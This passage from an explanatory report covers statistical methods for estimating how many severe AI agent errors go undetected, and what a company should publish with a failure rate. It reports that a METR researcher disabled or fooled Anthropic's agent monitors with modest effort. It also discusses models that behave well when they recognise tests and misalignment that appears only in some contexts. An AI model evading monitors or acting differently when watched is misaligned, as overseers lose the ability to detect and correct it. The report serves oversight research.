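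The company should count a planted error as detected only if it reaches the error log. Some of ProReviewer's failures were errors that appeared in its working notes but not in its final review. A test that counted those notes would overestimate how many errors anyone could act on.

Some detectors can't be tested with planted errors. A company can't let a planted payment error reach a customer to see whether the customer complains, so it has to remove the error first. The test therefore measures how well internal reviewers and monitors work, whereas $d_s$ also includes detection by customers, accountants and anyone else who might notice a real error.

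Researchers often measure false alarms on real cases and missed errors on planted ones. *To Err Is Human* (2025) evaluates an AI tool that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. People checked the mistakes the tool reported in 60 real papers. To measure how many it missed, the researchers planted 90 mistakes in 15 papers and ignored any that were already there. The first check is good evidence of how far to trust the tool's reports. Estimating how many mistakes the papers contain would still require assuming that the planted mistakes are as hard to find as the real ones.

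A low detection rate on planted errors is more informative than a high one. If reviewers miss most of the planted errors, even though these are conspicuous and the reviewers know about the test, they probably miss most real errors of that severity too. If they find nearly all the planted errors, those errors may have been easy to find.

A company can also estimate $a_s$ by planting errors among the runs in an audit. If the auditors find half of the planted severe errors, the company could double the audit's estimate of hidden severe errors from 49 to 98. But if the planted errors are easier to find than the hidden ones, and the auditors find 90% of the planted ones, the corrected estimate will be only 54.

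## Can several detectors together show what all of them missed?

A company often has more than one detector checking the same runs, such as an automated monitor and a human reviewer. The company can compare what each found to estimate how many errors both missed, without an audit or planted errors. This method is called capture–recapture, after the way biologists catch animals, mark them, release them and see how many they catch again. In this section, severity means potential harm.

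### Estimating the total from the overlap

Suppose a reviewer finds 30 severe errors and a monitor finds 24, including 18 of the reviewer's 30. The monitor therefore found 60% of the errors on the reviewer's list. If it also found 60% of all severe errors, its 24 finds imply a total of 40. The two detectors found 36 different errors between them, so both missed about four. In general, if two detectors find $n_1$ and $n_2$ errors, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

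$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Graunt used capture-recapture in the 1600s to estimate how common plague was in England, Laplace used it in 1802 to estimate the population of France, and Petersen used it in 1896 to count plaice, according to *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (Das, Kennedy and Jewell, 2021). Human rights groups now apply it to incomplete lists of victims to estimate how many people died in a war.

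The formula assumes that both detectors examined the same runs. If the monitor reads only coding runs and the reviewer reads only drafting runs, they have no errors in common, and the formula divides by zero. The company also has to recognise when both detectors have found the same error. If it fails to match six of the 18 shared errors because the detectors described them differently, the estimate rises from 40 to 60. False alarms usually inflate the estimate too, since they add to $n_1$ or $n_2$ but seldom to $m$.

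The detectors must also work independently. A reviewer who can see the monitor's flags will agree with them more often, which makes the estimate too low. Finally, at least one detector must be equally likely to find every error, which is the hardest assumption to satisfy.

### Errors that are hard for both detectors

Suppose an agent makes 100 severe errors, of which 20 are easy to see and 80 are hard. Each detector finds an easy error with probability 0.5 and a hard one with probability 0.02.

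| Severe errors | Number | Found by each detector | Found by both | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Hard | 80 | 1.6 | 0.03 | 76.8 |
| All | 100 | 11.6 | 5.03 | 81.8 |

With these average counts, the formula gives $11.6^2/5.03$, or about 27 errors. The two detectors found 18 different errors, so the company would conclude that they missed about nine, when they actually missed 82. The monitor found 43% of the errors on the reviewer's list but only 11.6% of all severe errors, because the list consists mostly of easy errors.

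To see how large the bias is in general, let $d_{1i}$ and $d_{2i}$ be the chances that the two detectors find error $i$, with averages $\bar{d}_1$ and $\bar{d}_2$ over all $N$ errors. The expected values of $n_1$ and $n_2$ are $N\bar{d}_1$ and $N\bar{d}_2$, and the expected overlap is

$$E[m] = \sum_i d_{1i}\,d_{2i} = N\left[\bar{d}_1\bar{d}_2 + \mathrm{Cov}(d_1, d_2)\right].$$

The estimate is therefore approximately

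$$\hat{N} \approx \frac{N}{1 + \mathrm{Cov}(d_1, d_2)/(\bar{d}_1\bar{d}_2)}.$$

If the same errors are hard for both detectors, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low. In the example the covariance is 0.037 and $\bar{d}_1\bar{d}_2$ is 0.013, so the estimate is too low by a factor of 3.7. With ten times as many runs, there would be 1,000 severe errors, and the company would estimate about 267.

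The covariance is zero if either detector has the same chance of finding every error. Ordinary reviewers and monitors almost never have this property, but a random audit does if the auditors recognise every error in the runs they check, because each run is equally likely to be selected.

Differences in detection between severities are easier to handle. The company can grade the errors it found and apply the formula to each severity separately, without knowing how severe the missed errors were. Suppose two independent detectors each find minor errors with probability 0.5, serious ones with probability 0.2 and severe ones with probability 0.02, as in the million-run example. Separate estimates for minor and serious errors would be about right. But each detector would find only about two of the 100 severe errors, and there is a 96% chance that the two detectors would find none of the same ones.

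The Chapman estimator, a widely used variant, avoids dividing by zero by adding one to each count and subtracting one from the result. It gives a total of eight when each detector finds two errors and no error is found by both. *Two-Way Capture-Recapture Methods with Emphasis on the Bootstrap* points out that it also requires two independent sources. Pooling all severities would give an estimate of about 10,650 errors, only 4% below the true total of 11,100, but nearly all of these errors are minor or serious.

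### Different totals from the same data

In the example with easy and hard errors, suppose there were 800 hard errors instead of 80, making the true total 820 instead of 100, and each detector found each one with probability 0.002 instead of 0.02. Each detector would still find 11.6 errors on average, and the expected overlap would fall only from 5.03 to 5.00, a difference no company could notice.

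More detectors reduce this problem but do not remove it. Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that reasonable models can predict almost identical observations from populations of very different sizes, so even a very large sample may not separate them. The same author gives worked examples in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004). They concern animals and repeated trapping, but the mathematics is the same for errors and several equally good detectors:

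| Number of detectors | Assumed spread of detection probabilities | Estimated number missed per 100 found |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Even, from 0.01 to 0.76 | 22 |
| 6 | Three groups, at 0.16, 0.45 and 0.69 | 15 |
| 5 | Logit-normal | 83 |
| 5 | Beta | 156 |

The two models with six detectors predict exactly the same data. In both, every case has at least a 5% chance that somebody will detect it, so the difference between them doesn't come from cases that are impossible to find. The logit-normal and beta models, two common choices of curve, predict slightly different data, but only an extremely large sample would show which was correct.

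Link also constructs an oddly shaped distribution that nobody using nine or fewer detectors could distinguish from an even spread. With nine, an analyst who assumed the even spread would estimate 11 missed cases per 100 found, when the right number was 19. Link argues that an analyst would never consider such a strange distribution, and so would never find out if it happened to be the true one.

Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, responded that the total can be identifiable within a given family of models. Link accepts this for the beta family. But the company would need a reason from outside the data to believe that its errors' chances of detection followed a beta distribution, and it is hard to think of one.

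A model with a few groups of errors, such as easy and hard, might seem safer. Aleshin-Guendel (2020), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Class Models for Multiple-Systems Estimation*, proved that a model with $J$ groups is identifiable only if there are at least $2J$ detectors, assuming that each detector's probabilities differ between groups. Two groups therefore need four detectors. With only two, the following explanations all predict that 27.6% of the detected errors were found by the first detector alone, 27.6% by the second alone and 44.8% by both:

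| Explanation | Missed per 100 found |
|---|---|
| All errors are equally easy to find | 17 |
| 86% have detection probability 0.495 and 14% have 0.99 | 28 |
| Half have detection probability 0.2475 and half have 0.7425 | 46 |

Analysts have often ignored this requirement. One popular program allows five groups by default, which would need ten detectors. Aleshin-Guendel cites several conflicts where the program's method was used to estimate the number of victims, and found that one public health study had used ten groups with three lists. A company also doesn't know how many groups of errors there are.

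### Lower bounds and thresholds

The overlap can still show that the total is at least a certain size. Chao (1987), in *Estimating the Population Size for Capture—Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability*, derived a lower bound from the cases that turn up only once or twice. The version in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) works as follows. Suppose $T$ detectors work independently, and each has the same chance $d_i$ of finding error $i$, though $d_i$ can vary between errors. Let $Q_k$ be the number of errors that exactly $k$ detectors find. Then

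$$E[Q_0] = \sum_i (1-d_i)^T, \qquad E[Q_1] = T\sum_i d_i(1-d_i)^{T-1},$$

$$E[Q_2] = \frac{T(T-1)}{2}\sum_i d_i^2(1-d_i)^{T-2}.$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that $(\sum x_i^2)(\sum y_i^2) \ge (\sum x_i y_i)^2$. Setting $x_i = (1-d_i)^{T/2}$ and $y_i = d_i(1-d_i)^{(T-2)/2}$ gives

$$E[Q_0] \ge \frac{T-1}{T} \times \frac{E[Q_1]^2}{2\,E[Q_2]}.$$

The intuition is that errors no detector found are, on average, at least as hard to find as those only one detector found. If the two groups are equally hard to find, the bound is close to the true number. Errors that nearly every detector finds have little effect on the bound.

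For two equally good detectors, adding this bound to the number of errors found gives exactly $n_1 n_2/m$. The estimate of 27 severe errors is therefore a valid lower bound on the true total of 100, even though it is a bad estimate of it. Here is how the bound would change if more detectors of the same kind checked the same runs:

| Detectors | Severe errors found | Lower bound on total |
|---|---|---|
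| 2 | 18 | 27 |
| 5 | 27 | 34 |
| 10 | 35 | 74 |
| 20 | 47 | 100 |

With 20 detectors, several detectors find each easy error, so nearly all the errors found only once or twice are hard ones. The bound then reaches the true total, because all the hard errors in the example are equally hard. If there were another 500 errors that no detector could find, the bound would still be 100. These figures also use average counts. In practice, the number of errors found exactly twice would be small, about four with 20 detectors, so the bound could easily be much higher or lower.

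Chao tested the method on populations of known size. In one test, researchers had set traps for 135 penned rabbits on 18 nights. Methods that assumed all rabbits were equally easy to catch gave estimates of 96 and 97, while Chao's gave 134, with a 95% confidence interval from 103 to 202. But for 14 sets of sightings of Edinburgh's 420 taxis, Chao's method gave estimates ranging from 253 to 691, so a "lower bound" from a small sample can exceed the true total by chance.

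More elaborate methods have a similar limit. *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Farcomeni and Tardella, 2012) argues that the model is identifiable if the analyst uses the full likelihood. But it also shows that the resulting estimate of the undetected share converges to the sharpest lower bound the data allow, which may be lower than the true share.

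Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, propose estimating the number of cases whose chance of detection by at least one detector exceeds a threshold $\alpha$, rather than the total number of cases. In an estimate of the total, a detected case with a 1-in-1,000 chance of detection stands for 1,000 cases, so a few such finds can dominate the result. If detection probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected squared error of one standard estimator is infinite, even if the analyst knows the detection probability of every case found. With the threshold, no detected case can stand for more than $1/\alpha$ cases.

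In simulated populations of 2,000 with four lists, the new model had a typical error of about 800 when it estimated the total, but about 200 with a threshold of 0.05 and 120 with a threshold of 0.25. When half the population was easy to find and half was hard, the 95% intervals from three conventional models contained the true total in 0%, 0% and 24% of simulations. The new model's intervals contained it in 99%, largely because they were so wide.

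In the example with two detectors, at least one of them has a 75% chance of catching an easy error and about a 4% chance of catching a hard one. With a threshold of 5%, the company's estimate would cover the 20 easy errors and leave out the 80 hard ones. The company can honestly report that estimate as long as it publishes the threshold too, but the method excludes severe errors that detectors usually miss.

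A small log also requires a high threshold. Johndrow and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold $\alpha$ so that the data would probably include at least one case from any sizeable group above it. By their formula, a company with 18 detected errors would need a threshold of about 0.38 for even a 50% chance of seeing an error from a group making up a tenth of the total.

### Adjusting for recorded features

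If recorded features explain why some errors are harder to find, the company can group errors by those features and apply the formula to each group separately. Das and colleagues illustrate this with two regions and two lists of people, and the same numbers can describe an error log. Suppose an agent makes 500 errors in coding runs and 500 in drafting runs. The monitor finds 90% of the coding errors and 10% of the drafting errors, and the reviewer does the reverse. Each finds 500 errors, but only 90 of them are the same, so the formula estimates a total of about 2,800. This time the estimate is too high, because the errors that are hard for one detector to find are easy for the other. Within each task, one detector finds 450 errors, the other finds 50, and 45 are found by both, so the formula gives $450 \times 50/45 = 500$, which is correct.

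This method needs features only for the detected errors. It assumes the two detectors are independent among errors with the same features, and requires some overlap for every combination of features. Machine learning can help when there are many features, but it does not remove either requirement.

If the company could record whether each severe error was easy or hard, it would get the right totals of 20 and 80. But the expected overlap for the hard errors is only 0.032. The agent would have to make about 3,100 severe errors before the company could expect the detectors to share even one hard error.

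Dulce Rubio and Kennedy (2024) write in *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* that the independence assumption can't be tested with two lists and implicitly requires the analyst to measure every relevant variable. A company can record the task and the length of a run, but it may have no measure of how plausible a wrong answer sounds. They also show that more lists permit a weaker assumption. For example, two detectors may need to be independent only among errors that all the other detectors missed. The assumption then covers fewer errors, but they are still the ones the company knows least about.

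### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI published figures from a system that monitors the coding agents its staff use. The monitor, a version of GPT-5.4, read everything an agent saw and did, including its written reasoning. It had covered tens of millions of trajectories, which are records of an agent's work. About 1,000 had triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system, and none had triggered an alert of the highest severity. The monitor had also flagged every case that employees reported.

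Treating the monitor and the employees as two detectors, every employee report is in the overlap, so $m = n_2$ and the formula reduces to $\hat{N} = n_1$. It implies that the monitor missed nothing. How much confidence this deserves depends partly on the number of reports:

| Employee reports, all flagged by the monitor | Lowest detection probability compatible with this at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
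| 5 | 55% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 100 | 97% |

With enough reports, complete overlap is good evidence that the monitor detects the kinds of behaviour that employees notice. This is valuable because employees can see consequences, such as a missing file, that do not appear in an agent's record. Complete overlap also suggests that the monitor could replace employee reports as the main source of alerts.

Even if the monitor flags every case that employees report, this doesn't show how often it detects behaviour that employees don't notice. Suppose agents made 100 severe errors, of which 20 were conspicuous. The monitor flags all 20, and employees report ten of them. The other 80 look like ordinary work, so employees report none of them and the monitor flags only two. Because the monitor has flagged every case that employees reported, the formula estimates a total of 22 errors instead of 100.

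The overlap also provides no direct evidence about the highest severity level, because the monitor flagged every case that employees reported but gave none of them the top rating. A human reviewer might disagree with some of the ratings, so the 1,000 moderate alerts could include a very severe error.

If the monitor raises no alerts at the highest level in $n$ trajectories, the rule for zero counts gives an upper bound of about $3/(n\,d_s)$ on the rate. "Tens of millions" is imprecise, so take 20 million as an example. If the monitor detects every case, the bound is 0.15 per million trajectories, or three cases in total. The bound rises to 150 cases if the monitor detects 2% of them, and to 3,000 if it detects one in 1,000. The bound on the number of cases is about $3/d_s$ regardless of the number of trajectories.

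More monitors would help most if they had different weaknesses. An OpenAI researcher has said that the company checks each trajectory several times with different monitors, including older models. The overlap between the cases these monitors flag could give a lower bound on the number of missed cases. But the monitors use the same records, and models from one developer may rate the same things as plausible, so their detection probabilities are probably strongly correlated. Twenty such monitors could be much less informative than the 20 independent detectors in the table above.

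The deliberate tests are a form of planted error, so they could provide separate evidence if OpenAI counted all of them, including those the monitor missed. An estimate of missed cases should exclude test alerts and false alarms from $n_1$, since neither is a real failure.

The zero applies only to monitored trajectories. OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic was outside the system, mostly from unusual or local set-ups. If the same share of trajectories was unmonitored, that would be up to 20,000 out of 20 million. Agents in unusual set-ups may also behave differently from the rest. The intrusions of June and July 2026 happened later, in training and evaluation runs. They do not contradict the March figures, but a rate for coding agents in everyday use could not have predicted them.

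## What can be claimed when the detection probability of severe errors is unknown?

A company may have to publish a failure rate before it has audited enough runs, or planted enough realistic errors, to know how often it detects severe ones. It can still publish a range, which will be narrower the more the company assumes about detection, so readers need to know what it assumed. In this section, severity means potential harm, except in the discussions of financial losses, incident databases and hospital patients.

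### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski developed worst-case bounds from the late 1980s onwards. They start from an identity:

$$P(\text{severe}) = P(\text{severe} \mid \text{checked})\,P(\text{checked}) + P(\text{severe} \mid \text{unchecked})\,P(\text{unchecked}).$$

The company knows every term on the right except $P(\text{severe} \mid \text{unchecked})$, which must lie between 0 and 1. The lowest possible rate comes from setting it to 0, which treats every unchecked run as a success, and the highest from setting it to 1, which treats every unchecked run as a severe failure. The two bounds differ by the share of runs that nobody checked.

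In the million-run example, only the 5,202 flagged runs have a confirmed verdict, and two of those contain severe errors. The true rate of severe errors is therefore at least 2 per million and at most 99.5%. Even if the company had checked 90% of its runs, the bounds would still be ten percentage points apart, too wide to be useful for an error that occurs once in 10,000 runs. Worst-case bounds work better when most cases have an answer. The worst-case bounds for the Slovenian independence vote, 69.4% and 90.4%, were only 21 points apart because most people had answered the survey.

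The company can narrow the bounds by adding assumptions:

| Added assumption | Most severe errors per million runs | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 994,800 | |
| A severe error is no more common in unflagged runs than in flagged ones | 384 | Flags mostly mark minor errors, and severe errors look like ordinary work |
| Each undetected severe error cost at least $100,000, and unexplained losses are at most $20 million | 202 | The loss has not happened yet, or a customer bore it |
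| Detectors find at least 2% of severe errors | 100 | Nobody has measured this |

These figures ignore chance variation in the count of two. The assumption about flagged and unflagged runs also implies that $d_{severe}$ is at least 0.005, because 384 severe errors with only two detected would mean a detection probability of 0.5%. This implication is easy to miss because every flagged run contains an error and most unflagged ones do not, which makes the assumption sound harmless. A random audit would let the company estimate the unknown term instead of relying on this assumption.

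Manski's bounds have had little influence so far on estimates of AI risk. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write the expected loss from an automated decision as

$$P(F) \times P(H \mid F, A) \times E[S \mid H],$$

where $F$ is a failure, $H$ is harm, $A$ is the level of automation and $S$ is the size of the loss. They name Manski's bounds among several methods that could help to test this framework on incident databases. Incident databases contain mostly failures that somebody noticed, so an analyst would need bounds on $P(F)$ at the very least.

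A single failure probability can hide the assumptions behind it, as Srivastava and Sah's own illustration shows. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes because of new software. Srivastava and Sah assume a 90% chance that a failure would lead to harm and a maximum exposure of $500 million, and calculate that the deployment had a 98% chance of failing. With an exposure of $1 billion, the same calculation would give 49%. The calculation also treats the actual loss as the expected loss, and we know about the deployment because it failed. Without a count of similar deployments that went well, one loss is compatible with almost any failure probability.

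### Tipping points

If a company only needs to know whether its failure rate is below some limit, it can work out how low the detection probability would have to be for the answer to change. This is called a tipping-point analysis.

Suppose the company tolerates one severe error per 20,000 runs, or 50 per million. The two severe errors in its log imply 50 in total if $d_{severe}$ is 0.04 and more if it is lower, so 0.04 is the tipping point.

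That calculation takes the count of two at face value. The exact 95% interval for the expected value of a Poisson count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.2. Dividing each end by 50 gives 0.005 and 0.14. If detectors find more than 14% of severe errors, the log is good evidence that the company meets its limit, and if they find less than 0.5%, it is good evidence that the company exceeds it. For anything in between, the log does not settle the matter. Here is how that changes with more runs and the same detected rate:

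| Runs | Severe errors in log | Evidence of exceeding the limit if $d_{severe}$ is below | Evidence of meeting the limit if $d_{severe}$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2 | 0.005 | 0.14 |
| 10 million | 20 | 0.024 | 0.062 |
| 100 million | 200 | 0.035 | 0.046 |

More runs bring both figures closer to 0.04, but they do not show whether the real detection probability is above or below 0.04. In the example, the real probability is 0.02, so the true rate is twice the limit.

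The company now only needs to find out whether its detectors catch more than 14% of severe errors. If they found 13 of 50 planted errors, the lower end of the 95% interval would be just above 14%. That would be enough if the planted errors were as hard to find as real ones.

Attempts to evade the detectors provide another kind of evidence. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR concludes that current models would find it very hard to evade them. One person's attempts do not give a percentage, but they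 suggest that the detection probability for deliberate misbehaviour could be anywhere from near zero to near one, depending on whether the monitors can read an agent's reasoning and whether that reasoning reveals its intentions.

Tipping points also help with comparisons. If a new version has half the detected rate of severe errors, it is safer than the old one as long as its severe errors are more than half as likely to be detected as the old version's. The company doesn't need to know either detection probability, only whether the new version's could plausibly be half the old version's or lower. It was that low in the earlier example, where the new version wrote more convincingly.

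The main danger is dismissing a low tipping point too quickly. The company in the example uses a detector that misses 98% of severe errors but works reasonably well on minor ones. Yet a manager might assume that nobody would use a detector that misses 96% of severe errors, because it sounds broken.

### What clinical trials have to report

Medical statisticians have long had to report results that depend on data they don't have, such as the health of patients who left a trial. *Sensitivity analysis method in the presence of a missing not at random, ordinal independent variable* (Dioni, Bureau and colleagues, 2025) describes a common approach, delta adjustment. The analyst fills in the missing values as if they were missing at random (MAR), shifts the filled-in values by an amount $\delta$, and repeats the main analysis to see how the result changes. The data contain no information about $\delta$,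 so its range has to come from experts or earlier studies.

The 500 confirmed errors from the earlier grading example show how this works. Staff graded 360 of them as mild and 40 as severe, and left 100 ungraded. Under MAR, 10 of the 100 are severe, which is odds of 1 to 9. The adjustment multiplies those odds:

| Odds of being severe, compared with MAR | Severe errors among the 100 ungraded | Severe errors in total |
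|---|---|---|
| Same | 10 | 50 |
| 3 times | 25 | 65 |
| 9 times | 50 | 90 |
| 27 times | 75 | 115 |

If the company wanted to claim that fewer than 80 of the 500 errors were severe, the tipping point would come when the odds that an ungraded error is severe are six times as high as under MAR. People who know why staff leave errors ungraded can discuss whether odds that high are plausible.

Dioni and colleagues applied a version of the method to Canadian trauma patients. Hospitals often fail to record a consciousness score for patients who arrive sedated or with a breathing tube, and for patients who react normally and have no head injury, so the score is more likely to be missing for both the very ill and the nearly well. In the analysis of deaths, the score was statistically significant under the MNAR assumptions they chose, but not under MCAR or MAR. They warn that researchers sometimes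 compare only MCAR with MAR and call that a sensitivity analysis. An AI company would make the same mistake if it tried several corrections that all assumed severe errors were as easy to detect as minor ones.

Guidance for clinical trials makes this kind of analysis part of the result. The US National Research Council's 2010 report on missing data, which Ren and colleagues call a landmark, recommends that researchers be required to report how sensitive their findings are to assumptions about why data are missing. Under the international guideline ICH E9(R1), which regulators adopted in 2019, researchers should define what they want to estimate before they choose a method, including, for example, whether a drug's effect covers what happens to patients after they stop taking it. They should then test how much the main estimate depends on its assumptions.

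That first step matters for AI systems too. In the earlier example of 100 deployments, the company could not have learned from any sensitivity analysis whether its customers needed the failure rate with some deployments withdrawn or the rate if all of them had kept running.

### A prior on the detection probability

Unlike bounds and tipping points, a Bayesian analysis includes how likely each detection probability is. The analyst specifies this by choosing a prior, a probability distribution that describes what somebody believes before seeing the data.

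Suppose two analysts study the million-run log. The first thinks $d_{severe}$ could equally well be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, and the second thinks it could be anything from 0.005 to 0.05. For the true rate, both start by treating every order of magnitude as equally likely. The log then teaches them nothing about $d_{severe}$, because it determines only the product of $r_{severe}$ and $d_{severe}$. The table shows how likely each would consider it that the true rate exceeds 50 per million:

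| Data | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| 2 severe errors in 1 million runs | Under 0.01% | 61% |
| 20 severe errors in 10 million runs | Under 0.01% | 76% |
| Unlimited runs with the same detected rate | 0% | 78% |

With more data of the same kind, the second analyst's probability converges to 78%, because 78% of that analyst's prior lies below the tipping point of 0.04. More of this data will not bring analysts with different priors into agreement, although Bayesians often say that enough data will.

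Testing the detectors on realistic planted errors could help the analysts agree. If the detectors found one of 50, the first analyst would have to admit that the prior was wrong. A prior that gives no probability to detection probabilities below 0.2 will still give them none after such a result, so it is safer to spread some probability over the whole range.

The argument for using a prior is that everybody already has beliefs about detection. A company that divides its count of detected errors by 0.5 has in effect chosen a prior that puts all the probability on a detection probability of 0.5. If the company states a distribution instead, readers can see what it believes and substitute their own distribution if they disagree. The company can also combine an engineer's judgement with the results of a small test consistently.

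The argument against this is that experts learned what they know mostly from detected errors. Srivastava and Sah suggest starting with a prior for harm based on typical rates in the relevant field and refining it as incident data accumulate. If both sources leave out the same hidden failures, the estimate will become more precise without becoming more accurate. A developer also has an obvious reason to favour the first analyst's prior over the second's, and a headline such as "99.99% likely to meet the limit" would hide that nearly all of that confidence came from the choice of prior. At a minimum, the developer should publish results for several priors, including one chosen by somebody who expects detection to be poor.

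### When to give no estimate

Sometimes the range the evidence supports is too wide to be worth publishing as an estimate. Mengesha and colleagues sort estimates of AI harm into four tiers according to the evidence behind them. Tier 1 estimates come directly from an authoritative source, such as a register of vehicle crashes. In Tier 2, an analyst combines several partial sources, and in Tier 3, experts suggest a plausible range. If that range covers more than two orders of magnitude, or the experts cannot agree, the case belongs in Tier 4 and the analyst gives no estimate. Mengesha and colleagues consider abstaining a valid finding, because it shows that current evidence can't establish even the order of magnitude.

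Suppose the company's experts agree that $d_{severe}$ is between 0.01 and 0.5. Dividing the two detected errors by these values gives 4 to 200 severe errors per million runs. This is a 50-fold range, so the company could publish it. But if the company also allows for chance variation in the count, the range grows to about 0.5 to 720, a factor of nearly 1,500, and by this rule the company should abstain.

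Even when the detection probability is unknown, the harm already on record gives a minimum. Mengesha and colleagues treat it as a hard lower bound because the true total can't be smaller. In practice, the recorded total can itself be uncertain. For chatbots that encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm in 2025, their search of the AI Incident Database produced 12 matching entries and a harm count between 10,014 and 110,025. The range is wide because some entries describe many cases at once, and the software had to estimate how many. The lower bound could therefore be eleven times too high, so it helps to separate confirmed individual cases from estimates.

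Letting companies abstain from publishing a rate without consequences creates a bad incentive, because the company with the worst detectors would have the best excuse to abstain. A regulator could avoid this by treating an abstention as a failure to show that the company meets the limit, but not as proof that the company exceeds it.

### An AI company's own risk report

The range is widest when a company has no confirmed cases of the failure it is most worried about. Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it does not know about. It gives four supporting arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial, the processes used to train these models, and its alignment assessment. It concludes from each only that such misalignment is "unlikely"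 or "somewhat unlikely".

The stronger overall claim therefore depends on how independent the arguments are. Suppose two tests would each miss severe misalignment 30% of the time. If they fail for unrelated reasons, both will miss it 9% of the time. If they can fail for the same reason, for example because the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, both could miss it up to 30% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

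Among other limitations, it says that some misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be "harder to find and more harmful than we expect". In that case, $d_s$ would fall as severity rises, and the absence of known cases would be least reassuring for the most severe errors.

Anthropic states its conclusions in words rather than rates, and these conclusions can change when it learns more about its detectors. According to a blog post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons of known types, after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The absence of alerts during those months was weaker evidence than it had seemed.

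METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarises METR as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. However, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says that Anthropic made no redactions and that METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text.

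Reviewers with this level of access can judge whether Anthropic's conclusions follow from its evidence. They can't search for incidents that Anthropic missed, so their agreeing with Anthropic adds little evidence that there were none, and the report and the review can't be treated as two detectors in a capture–recapture estimate. The researcher who tried to fool Anthropic's monitors produced less reassuring but more direct evidence about detection. Jurkovic and colleagues expect future reviews to have different terms, and their agreement to investigate the four intrusions gives METR much broader access.

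### What to publish with a failure rate

There is no agreed format for this information. Mengesha and colleagues note that EU rules require some AI providers to collect and analyse data after release, but do not specify how to analyse it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that discussion of auditing AI companies is premature because the companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anybody could clearly verify or refute. A failure rate could be such a claim if the company published enough information alongside it.

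The table lists what readers would need, with invented entries for the million-run log:

| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| What counts as a severe error, and whether by actual or potential harm | Could have cost a customer over $100,000 if nobody had caught it |
| Which runs the rate covers, and when counting stopped | All customer runs from January to June, counted at the end of September |
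| Who or what looked for errors, and any gaps | A monitor read every run except during nine days in May, and reviewers read 20,000 runs |
| The number detected, with an interval for chance | Two severe errors, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 7.2 for the expected count |
| Evidence about detection at that severity | No audit or planted errors yet; staff estimates range from 0.01 to 0.5 |
| The resulting range for the true rate | About 0.5 to 720 per million runs |
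| The tipping point for any limit | The log supports meeting the limit of 50 per million only if detectors find over 14% of severe errors |
| Who chose the assumptions, and what outside reviewers saw | The company's safety team; an outside reviewer read the report but no transcripts |

The company should also say whether its detectors or the time it allowed for late discoveries have changed since its last report. With the entries above, it could report two detected severe errors per million runs, but it could not claim to meet its limit of 50.
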